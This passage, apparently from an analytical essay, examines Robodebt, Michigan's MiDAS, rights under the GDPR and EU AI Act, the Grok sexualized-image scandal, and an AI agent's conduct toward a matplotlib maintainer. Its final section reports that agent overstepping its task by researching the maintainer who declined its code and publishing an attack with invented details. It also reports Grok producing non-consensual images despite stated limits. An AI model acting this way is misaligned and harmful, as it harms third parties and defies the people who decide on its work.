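where n is the number of fortnights on the benefit, r is the rate at which the benefit falls, Y is the year's earnings and f is the amount she may earn freely.

Another woman might earn A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and claim benefits for 13 of those fortnights without reporting the income. The formula gives her the same debt, and in her case the debt is correct. Both women have the same annual income, so nobody could use that figure alone to tell them apart.

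Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains why steady income was a poor assumption for people on benefits. Many do not work standard full-time hours, and students' hours change with the academic year, which does not match the tax year.

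The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. The method therefore almost never produced the right figure, although some people owed a smaller or larger sum rather than nothing.

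A person could correct the error by sending in payslips, but she had to find them first, and the department was checking payments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Managers in Hirschman's examples could mistake silence for satisfaction, but under Robodebt, when a person did not respond, the department used her averaged income to calculate a debt.

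### Why leaving did not help

A claimant who left the benefit system lost the income she lived on, and leaving did not cancel the debt, which concerned payments she had already received. Many people had stopped claiming years before the letter arrived.

The government made debts harder to escape as the scheme went on. A 2016 law removed the six-year limit on recovering them and allowed the department, in some circumstances, to stop debtors from going overseas. In June 2018 the minister, Michael Keenan, approved a proposal to use these travel bans against people with Robodebt debts, saying "We can go harder with this measure." People who had stopped receiving benefits long ago could therefore be barred from leaving Australia.

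Exit would have put no pressure on the government anyway. A government that wants to cut welfare spending saves money when a claimant leaves, so L, the value of keeping a citizen in Clark and colleagues' game, may even be negative.

### Winning an appeal without changing the rule

Most people who appealed won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that averaged income was not enough evidence of a debt and that the department had acted unlawfully. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled the same way four more times that year and that the department appealed against none of the five decisions. Across the whole tribunal, the article counts 431 cases in which members were not satisfied by an averaged debt and 114 in which they accepted averaging. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*,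 Shorten, then the minister responsible, gave a slightly lower figure of 424 successful cases. On either count, nearly four in five of these claimants won.

Other claimants rarely heard about Carney's ruling, because the tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. A person who received the same kind of letter the next week therefore could not cite the ruling. It also did not oblige the department to change how it treated anyone else. A Federal Court judgment would have done so, but the case would reach that court only if somebody appealed, and the claimant had no reason to appeal because she had won.

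The department could also have acted on the ruling voluntarily. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the ruling. The department had about 13,000 decisions a year to deal with, so a single one was easy to miss. But her staff had included this one in a summary of cases on averaging, and the department's chief lawyer had received that summary by May 2017. The department therefore failed partly because it overlooked the ruling and partly because senior people who had received it did not follow it up.

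An agency can also gain by losing quietly. Suppose it has demanded A$2,000 from each of 1,000 people, A$2 million in all. Ten people appeal and eight win, which costs it A$16,000 if it accepts the decisions. If it takes one of them to court and loses, it may have to give up the whole A$2 million. Let p be the chance that it would lose in court. Leaving legal fees aside, it does better to accept the eight defeats if

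p × 2,000,000 > 16,000

which is true whenever p is above 0.8 per cent. More generally, an agency that cares only about money should accept its defeats if its chance of losing in court is greater than the share of all debtors who appeal and win.

Publishing the rulings would change this calculation. If news of the eight victories led 400 people to appeal and 320 of them won, accepting the defeats would cost the agency A$640,000. It would then do better to go to court if its chance of losing there was below 32 per cent. Publication would help people who never appeal, because it would give the agency a reason to get the legal question settled.

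Officials at the department may not have made such a calculation, but the effect on other claimants was the same either way. The Royal Commission blamed a culture in which officials did not examine serious challenges to the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court, which later said that the government could have avoided much hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing so that a court could decide.

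### Complaints, newspapers and the Ombudsman

Public criticism grew quickly in December 2016, soon after the department had moved the process online and greatly increased its use. Newspapers reported false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, objected to averaging and to making recipients disprove a debt. Inside the department, compliance officer Colleen Taylor had raised concerns with her supervisors in early 2016, and in January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns.

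In response to the complaints, the department added a manual step from February 2017 before it used an average to calculate a debt. Until August, it also suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but not completed a review. These changes made the system easier to use but kept the averaging rule. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averages in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations.

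About 80 per cent of people who received a first letter in the second half of 2016 ended up with a debt. The more serious errors were in this group, but outsiders could not see them without access to people's payslips. Part of the public argument focused instead on the other 20 per cent, which critics described as the error rate. Officials could answer that the first letter was only a request for information.

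Speaking out was also risky. The minister at the time, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to counter criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families thought the scheme had contributed, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, was in a better position to challenge the rule. He opened an investigation in early 2017 and asked for the legal advice on averaging. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Its officials first withheld this advice, then sent it with a newer opinion in favour of averaging and falsely claimed that the scheme had changed between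 the two. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating lawfully.

That finding probably made the scheme harder to stop. For the next two years, both departments answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report. In 2019, the Ombudsman drafted a section on the scheme's legality for a follow-up report, but removed it after the new head of Human Services pressed him to. An ombudsman can investigate on behalf of people who never complained, but depends on the agency for much of the information.

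The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that another had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while both departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions.

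### The courts and the settlements

Carney's ruling was one of several legal warnings before averaging ended.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may not fit the law | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal they send to Cabinet |
| March 2017 | The tribunal rules that averaging is unlawful | The department does not appeal |
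| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sends draft advice against averaging | Nobody has it finalized or briefs the minister |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that a claimant suing in the Federal Court has good prospects | The department takes five months to ask the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of the process are unlawful | The government stops relying on averages alone eight weeks later |

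Madeleine Masterton, the claimant in the fourth row, sued on 4 February 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Her lawyers brought a test case, seeking a judgment on the rule as well as on her debt. Five days later the department recalculated the debt, and eventually dropped it. If she owed nothing, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

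The strategy failed because another claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in June 2019. In October the government's own barrister advised that it had no properly arguable defence. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone, and eight days later it consented to a court order that Amato's debt was invalid. It closed the scheme completely on 30 June 2020. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, records that Scott Morrison apologised that month. He had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister in 2015 and was by then prime minister.

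Courts succeeded where complaints had failed because the government needed legal permission to collect the debts, and a court could withhold that permission for every claimant at once. This explains why officials could tolerate hundreds of defeats in the tribunal and still work hard to avoid one in the Federal Court. Complaints gave claimants little leverage because the government did not need their money or labour, and it had little to fear from their votes while many other voters approved of tough welfare checks.

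A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, began on the day averaging ended. It sought to recover money, since the government had already stopped using the rule. According to The Conversation, the November 2020 settlement provided A$751 million in repaid debts and A$112 million in interest. The government also cancelled debts that people had not yet paid. The A$112 million included legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

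The Royal Commission revealed what officials had known, which the class action had not done. A new government set up the Commission in August 2022, after winning the May election. The claimants' lawyers then used its evidence to appeal against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the cost of the deal at up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. In the announcement *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said the compensation reflected the harm to vulnerable Australians.

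The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that there are about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. People who did not register in time receive nothing from the new settlement but keep any earlier refund. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who choose a fixed payment should have it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028 or later, so some people will be compensated more than ten years after the debt.

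### The same error in Michigan

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013, a computer system called MiDAS issued fraud findings without human review. In some cases, it had spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over 13 weeks before doing so. The state added penalties of up to four times the benefit. Michigan stopped issuing fraud findings this way in September 2015, a few months after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court.

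The state then reviewed 22,427 of the findings and reversed 20,965, or 93 per cent. This result is worse than a comparison with the Australian figure of 95 per cent suggests, because Michigan had wrongly accused these people of fraud, while the Australian figure includes debts that were only the wrong size. Michigan stopped its automated findings after about two years, but claimants waited much longer for damages. The state's Supreme Court accepted only in July 2022 that they could sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

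### Rights to refuse, contest or have a decision explained

In an early proposal, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argued for keeping both exit and voice open to everyone an AI system affects. For exit, they ask whether people can withdraw fully and safely, and whether they have another system to use. For voice, they ask whether people have a clear way to make proposals, and whether anyone considers and tests those proposals and keeps people informed. They also want developers to keep open the option of not building a system if disagreement persists.

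Robodebt would have immediately failed the test of exit proposed by Dobbe and colleagues. It could have passed a superficial check of voice, since claimants had a tribunal and an ombudsman, but the department did not use their findings to test the rule. Dobbe and colleagues do not advocate particular laws, so their proposal leaves open who would make an unwilling agency do this. Several newer laws give people enforceable rights, but what a person can achieve with those rights varies from law to law.

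| Law | What a person gets | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Partial exit from automation, or voice through human review | One decision, though a regulator can stop the practice |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explanation | One decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Voice, through a complaint to a regulator | Potentially the whole system |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | One decision |
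| California's rules from 2027 | Partial exit from automation or a human appeal, plus explanation | One decision |

The exit in this table is limited. A person can ask a human to decide her case, but she still has to deal with the same bank, employer or agency.

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A benefits agency would usually rely on the third, so a claimant's protection depends largely on what the authorizing law says. Robodebt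 would have had trouble relying on this exception, because no law authorized its use of averages.

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited a similar argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. It also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which companies must obey even if nobody objects. Such a rule protects people like the 60 per cent who did not respond in the Robodebt pilot.

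People have used these rights, mostly with help from organizations. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions. The outcome of many of the disputes depended on whether a human had really been involved. A campaign group supported several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether other drivers should get their accounts back.

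Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in a 2025 case in which a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used personal data to reach its result. A formula alone would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

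An explanation would have been unusually useful to the woman with the A$5,850 debt. If the department had told her that it assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, she would have seen the mistake and known which payslips to look for. She could also have told other people, which claimants could not easily do with unpublished tribunal rulings. An explanation may reveal much less to someone with a credit score built from hundreds of variables, because they cannot see an obvious error in it. They would also need some other right to get the decision changed.

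The EU AI Act adds a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The authority can require changes to a system or have it withdrawn, so one complaint could protect many people. It must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the person who complained to a remedy.

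Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organization relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The affected person can ask for the main reasons for the decision and the part the system played in it. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision.

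Claimants may have to wait to use Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as benefits to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so claimants may get little use from it before then. It has no record of use yet.

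The AI Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt followed such a rule when it divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. The GDPR's rights apply whether or not a system counts as AI, so they are more useful against crude automation.

California's rules apply to businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in important decisions about credit, housing, education, jobs or health care. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people beforehand and let them opt out. It doesn't have to allow the opt-out if people can appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision, or for some decisions about hiring and school admissions. People can also ask how the technology reached its result. The rules do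 not cover government agencies, so neither a Robodebt claimant nor an unemployed person accused through MiDAS could have used them.

Australia has done less to create rights to contest automated decisions than the Royal Commission recommended. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear path to have them reviewed, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant points of law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and on answering the Ombudsman. But in March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a law on automated decisions (*NACC's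 report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

Publishing the rule would arguably do more for claimants than another individual right. Had it been published, anyone who understood fortnightly benefits could have found the flaw in Robodebt without seeing a payslip, and a charity could have challenged it before the first letter went out. A claimant who has already received a demand needs a right to contest it, and the agency should have to stop collecting while she does. But that right protects other claimants only if someone is required to check whether the same mistake affects them.

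Most of these rights belong to people who have had a decision made about them by an agency or company. Article 85 is broader because it lets anyone complain, including someone harmed by an AI system that made no decision about her. She would still have to find the right authority and show that somebody had broken the Act, and the harm might spread to other people while the authority decided what to do.

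## Grok's sexualized images of people who never used it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results on X for anyone to see. Most of the people shown were women, and some were children. No agency had made a decision about them, so unlike Robodebt claimants they had nothing to appeal.

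The people shown in these images could not cancel Grok, because they had never used it. Those with X accounts could close their accounts, but anyone could still upload a photograph of them found elsewhere. A woman who left X would stop seeing what people posted about her, which would make those posts harder to report. In early January the Women and Equalities Committee of Britain's House of Commons stopped using X because of the images, but Grok continued to produce them.

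Hirschman touched on both problems in 1970. In a footnote he considered the "nonconsumer", who buys nothing from a firm but suffers from its pollution, and suggested that this person's voice could usefully supplement competition. In chapter 7 he discussed public evils, which still affect people after they leave the organization that produces them. For example, a parent who moves her child to a private school still lives among people the public school taught badly. Since she cannot fully leave, she has a reason to stay and object. In *The political ecology of voice (PEV)*, Gonzalez later used Hirschman's ideas to build a framework for studying pollution.

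Each Grok image harmed mainly the person in it, so the comparison with polluted air is loose. But anyone with a photograph online was at risk, even after quitting X. The nonconsumer's voice also matters more here than with pollution, because a factory's customers rarely want its smoke, whereas Grok's users asked for these images. Satisfied users gave xAI no reason to stop, and a competitor might have won them over by refusing less. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok lacked safeguards because xAI had put speed, edginess and market value first.

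### From the first complaints to the January restrictions

The complaints began after xAI added a button just before Christmas that let users edit any image on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, and India's government gave X 72 hours to act. X's first formal reply, at the start of January, put the responsibility on users and did not say that X would change Grok. It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Cress and McMahon (2026) in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

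The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December and used an AI tool to pick out the sexualized ones. Scaling up from the sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualized images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,500 and 27,500. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of children, which treats the estimate as a minimum.

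The total of 3 million needs more caution because the group counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualized and did not look at the prompts. Some of the people may have been invented, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a smaller study by the research group AI Forensics, which used 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Neither study gives the number of people harmed, but both show that making sexualized images of people was a common use of Grok.

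xAI restricted Grok in steps. It first removed the media tab from Grok's account, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*, which made the images harder to browse but no harder to make. On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. The next day xAI limited image-making through Grok's X account to paying subscribers.

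Subscribers could still continue, and others could use the separate Grok app. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who campaigns against such tools, said on 12 January that people were still using the app to make explicit images of her.

By then governments had begun to block Grok. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines within days. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In the most serious cases, a court could also order advertisers to withdraw or internet providers to block the site.

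On 14 January, California's attorney general also opened an investigation. The same day, X announced that Grok's account would stop editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Storey reports in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that X also promised to stop users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where that was illegal. The three Asian governments restored access by early February, after the company gave them assurances.

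### Which pressure changed Grok

Several kinds of pressure preceded almost every change, so timing alone cannot show which of them mattered.

| Change to Grok | Pressure just before it | Evidence that the pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Media tab removed, early January | Complaints on X and in the press | Timing only |
| Image-making on X limited to subscribers, 9 January | Ofcom's deadline and the Commission's order | Timing only |
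| Limits on images of real people on X, 14 January | Three investigations or inquiries and two national blocks | Timing, and limits that depend on local law |
| Similar limits in the separate Grok service, January | Talks with Ofcom | Ofcom's own account |
| UK limits on pornography and companion chatbots, by October | Further talks with Ofcom | Ofcom's account, and limits for UK users only |

Where xAI's restrictions apply is better evidence of why it acted than when they began. The geographical limits suggest that xAI was responding at least partly to governments, since shame about the images or fear of losing advertisers would have given it little reason to check whether they were illegal in the user's country. The last change is stronger evidence, because a company that had changed its mind about pornography would be unlikely to have restricted it only in Britain. However, the British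 limits mainly protect children from seeing pornography, rather than protecting the people in the images.

The fourth change is surprising because Ofcom had no power to investigate the separate service. Britain's Online Safety Act covers X as a place where users share content, but has gaps in how it covers chatbots. Yet Ofcom reported in October that xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had restricted the separate service "following engagement with Ofcom". A regulator has an interest in taking credit for such changes, and xAI may have wanted the same rules on both services. It may also have expected the government to close the gaps in the Act. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that other regulators, including Britain's data protection authority, also opened investigations.

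No public evidence connects the changes to customers leaving. A boycott would have had little effect on subscribers who were paying partly for fewer restrictions.

### Whether the restrictions worked

After the January announcement, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok by asking it to sexualize clothed photographs of themselves and one another. As part of the test, they told it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January, a difference that could be due to chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualized images on the earlier scale.

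The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced the number of sexualized images appearing in public much more than they reduced what Grok would produce in private. That helped victims, since an image does more damage when thousands of strangers see it, but a user could still make one privately and post it elsewhere. These results are also hard to reconcile with Ofcom's statement that xAI restricted the separate service in January. The restriction may have come after the tests, covered only some requests, or failed to work.

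In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. A company can stop new images without deleting old ones, so this doesn't prove that the limits on making them had failed. But old images continue to harm the women in them until someone removes them.

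The official investigations have been slow. Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. By 14 October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on handling reports and complaints, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December.

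Vergnolle examined X's conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok in any of them. In one, it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. If the European Commission agrees, platforms could no longer leave a chatbot out of their reports by treating it as a separate product.

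Victims have also sued xAI. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, did so in New York in January. According to her lawsuit, she told Grok that she did not consent, and it replied that it would not alter her images without permission, but this promise did not stop it from making more for other users. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring her case there. Someone who had never joined X would not have accepted those terms and might be freer to choose a court. Other lawsuits that Vergnolle cites accuse xAI of leaving out standard safeguards and of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. xAI may be able to rebut these allegations.

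### From complaint to law

In November 2025, before the edit button appeared, the European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act to simplify its rules for business. Antena 3 reports that member states and the European Parliament used this revision to ban the practice after the Grok case. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the amendments through Parliament, said people saw a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes, according to Euronews (2026). Parliament backed a ban in March by 569 votes to 45, as Heise's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* reports. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and the ban applied from 2 December, less than a year after the first complaints.

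The EU ban covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell a system made for this purpose or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against it, and deployers may not use a system to make such images. The requirement for safety measures matters most for Grok, because it is a general chatbot. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

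National laws differ in whom they target. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares it, so the law applies to the user who typed the prompt. The British government also planned to ban nudification tools, but Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, asks whether the ban would cover a system like Grok, which has many uses. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

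A law passed in response to a scandal can still be hard to enforce. On 3 December, one day after the EU's ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* had reported earlier that regulators were still working out how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. The Commission began with companies it could easily find, asking Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services.

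### What victims can demand

A victim's rights depend on where she is and whether she wants one image removed or the system changed.

| From whom | What she can ask for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| X or another platform | Removal of an image | The next image |
| Police or prosecutors | Action against the user who made it | Users they cannot trace |
| Ofcom | Consideration of her complaint when it investigates a platform | An order to remove her image |
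| An EU authority under the AI Act | Enforcement of the ban against the vendor or deployer | A guaranteed remedy for her |
| A court | An order or damages, depending on the country | Victims who cannot afford to sue |

She does not have to be a customer to use most of these channels. Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can report illegal content to a platform. The Online Safety Act goes further, requiring platforms to accept reports and complaints from "affected persons", a term that includes people who do not use the service but appear in its content. This gives Hirschman's nonconsumer something close to a legal right of voice. Ofcom is still investigating X over this duty, among others.

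Removing an image helps the woman it depicts, but only after the harm, and she has to ask again for each new image. Only a change to the system protects her from the next user, and she cannot order one. The EU ban may give her more influence. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), individuals and organizations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court to enforce the rules. A vendor that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An organization could bring a case for victims who lack the money or do not want to be named, but nobody yet knows what proof a court would require.

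### Why xAI responded to outsiders

People had used specialist apps to make sexualized images for years before Grok, but victims' complaints had not brought a response this fast. Comparing those apps with Grok suggests why, although Grok also differed in its scale and in Musk's fame.

Because Grok posted the images in public under its own name, journalists and researchers could count them, and X could not plausibly deny that its system had produced them. Hirschman's neighbours harmed by pollution had a similar advantage when they could see which chimney the smoke came from. A victim of a private app, by contrast, may never learn that the image exists.

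Some victims could also complain publicly and be heard, Asato as a member of parliament and St. Clair because she could attract reporters and lawyers. Their complaints helped others, because xAI could not easily add a safeguard for well-known women alone. But complaining publicly drew them more attention from the people making the images. Children and women who wanted privacy had to rely on others to speak for them.

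Regulators also knew which company to contact about Grok, which they often do not with an anonymous website or, as may increasingly happen, an AI agent. X needed access to national markets, advertisers and app stores, and governments could threaten all three. A victim had nothing to withhold from X, so L, in Clark and colleagues' terms, was zero for her, but it was well above zero for a government that could shut X out of a country. Indonesia's threat was credible because it had already carried it out, and its people could use other chatbots in the meantime.

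Fines work through a similar calculation. A company that cares only about money will drop a harmful feature if

p × F > B

where p is the chance of a fine, F is its size and B is what the feature earns. Suppose that a feature earns £900,000 and the fine would be £18 million. The company should drop it if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 5 per cent. It can therefore give way before a regulator has decided anything, which may be what happened in January.

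Slow investigations matter for the same reason. If companies come to believe that regulators will not finish a case, p falls and the threat deters them less. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will join Musk's challenge to an earlier EU fine on X. Vergnolle sees the Grok investigation as a test of whether the Commission will enforce its rules under that pressure, since few people dispute that images of child abuse are illegal.

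National regulators also can't fully protect people in their own countries when X blocks a feature only where it is illegal, because the block depends on the user's location. A British woman is protected from a user in London but not from one in a country without such a law. Leaving X would not protect her from either, which is why Hirschman's account of public evils applies here.

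## AI agents that act on strangers

Grok's users asked for the images that hurt other people, but an AI agent can also harm someone whom neither its vendor nor its deployer had in mind, because that person is blocking its task. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, declined a code change from an agent using the name MJ Rathbun. Within hours, the agent published an attack on his character.

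### A declined contribution

Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, but a maintainer must accept it before it takes effect. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a surge of poor AI-written proposals that volunteers were struggling to check. The project therefore required a human to take part in every proposal and show that they understood it.

The agent picked a task meant for beginners. Shambaugh had found a way to speed up a common operation, measured the gain and written up the solution. He explained that this took longer than making the change himself, but he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. The agent changed three files and reported that the operation now took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a saving of 36 per cent. Shambaugh closed the request because he had reserved the task for people.

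The agent then looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Its main evidence of hypocrisy was that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speed improvement from him. The post also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) quotes the comment in which the agent sent Shambaugh a link to the post and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder." A further post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed the refusal as an obstacle and the first post as a counterattack. It gave the next steps as seeing how Shambaugh responded and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

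This was voice in Hirschman's broad sense, and an appeal to the other maintainers would have been ordinary. But the effort that discourages many people from complaining was no obstacle for the agent. It could research and write an attack faster than any person, while Shambaugh spent hours that day answering it.

Shambaugh first replied on GitHub, explaining why the project kept some tasks for newcomers. He told the agent that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see what happened. If the agent disagreed with a decision, he said, it should first ask for an explanation. He also held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. He wrote the reply mostly for other agents that might read the page later.

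The agent apologized in the discussion and in a new post, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. It made no more personal attacks, which may be a real change in conduct. Shambaugh's reply may not have been the reason, because the agent's deployer had meanwhile told it to "act more professional".

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his account or the full discussion. The agent was right that he had rejected the code without reviewing it. When the maintainers did discuss the improvement, they decided it depended too much on the particular computer to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

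### The person running the agent

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The agent's accounts didn't reveal who had deployed it. Shambaugh publicly asked the deployer to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and the deployer did so six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the deployer called the project a social experiment to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software.

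In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the deployer described telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on one of its proposals, the deployer usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". These reports were the only way an outsider's objection could reach someone with authority over the agent, and the deployer had chosen not to deal with them.

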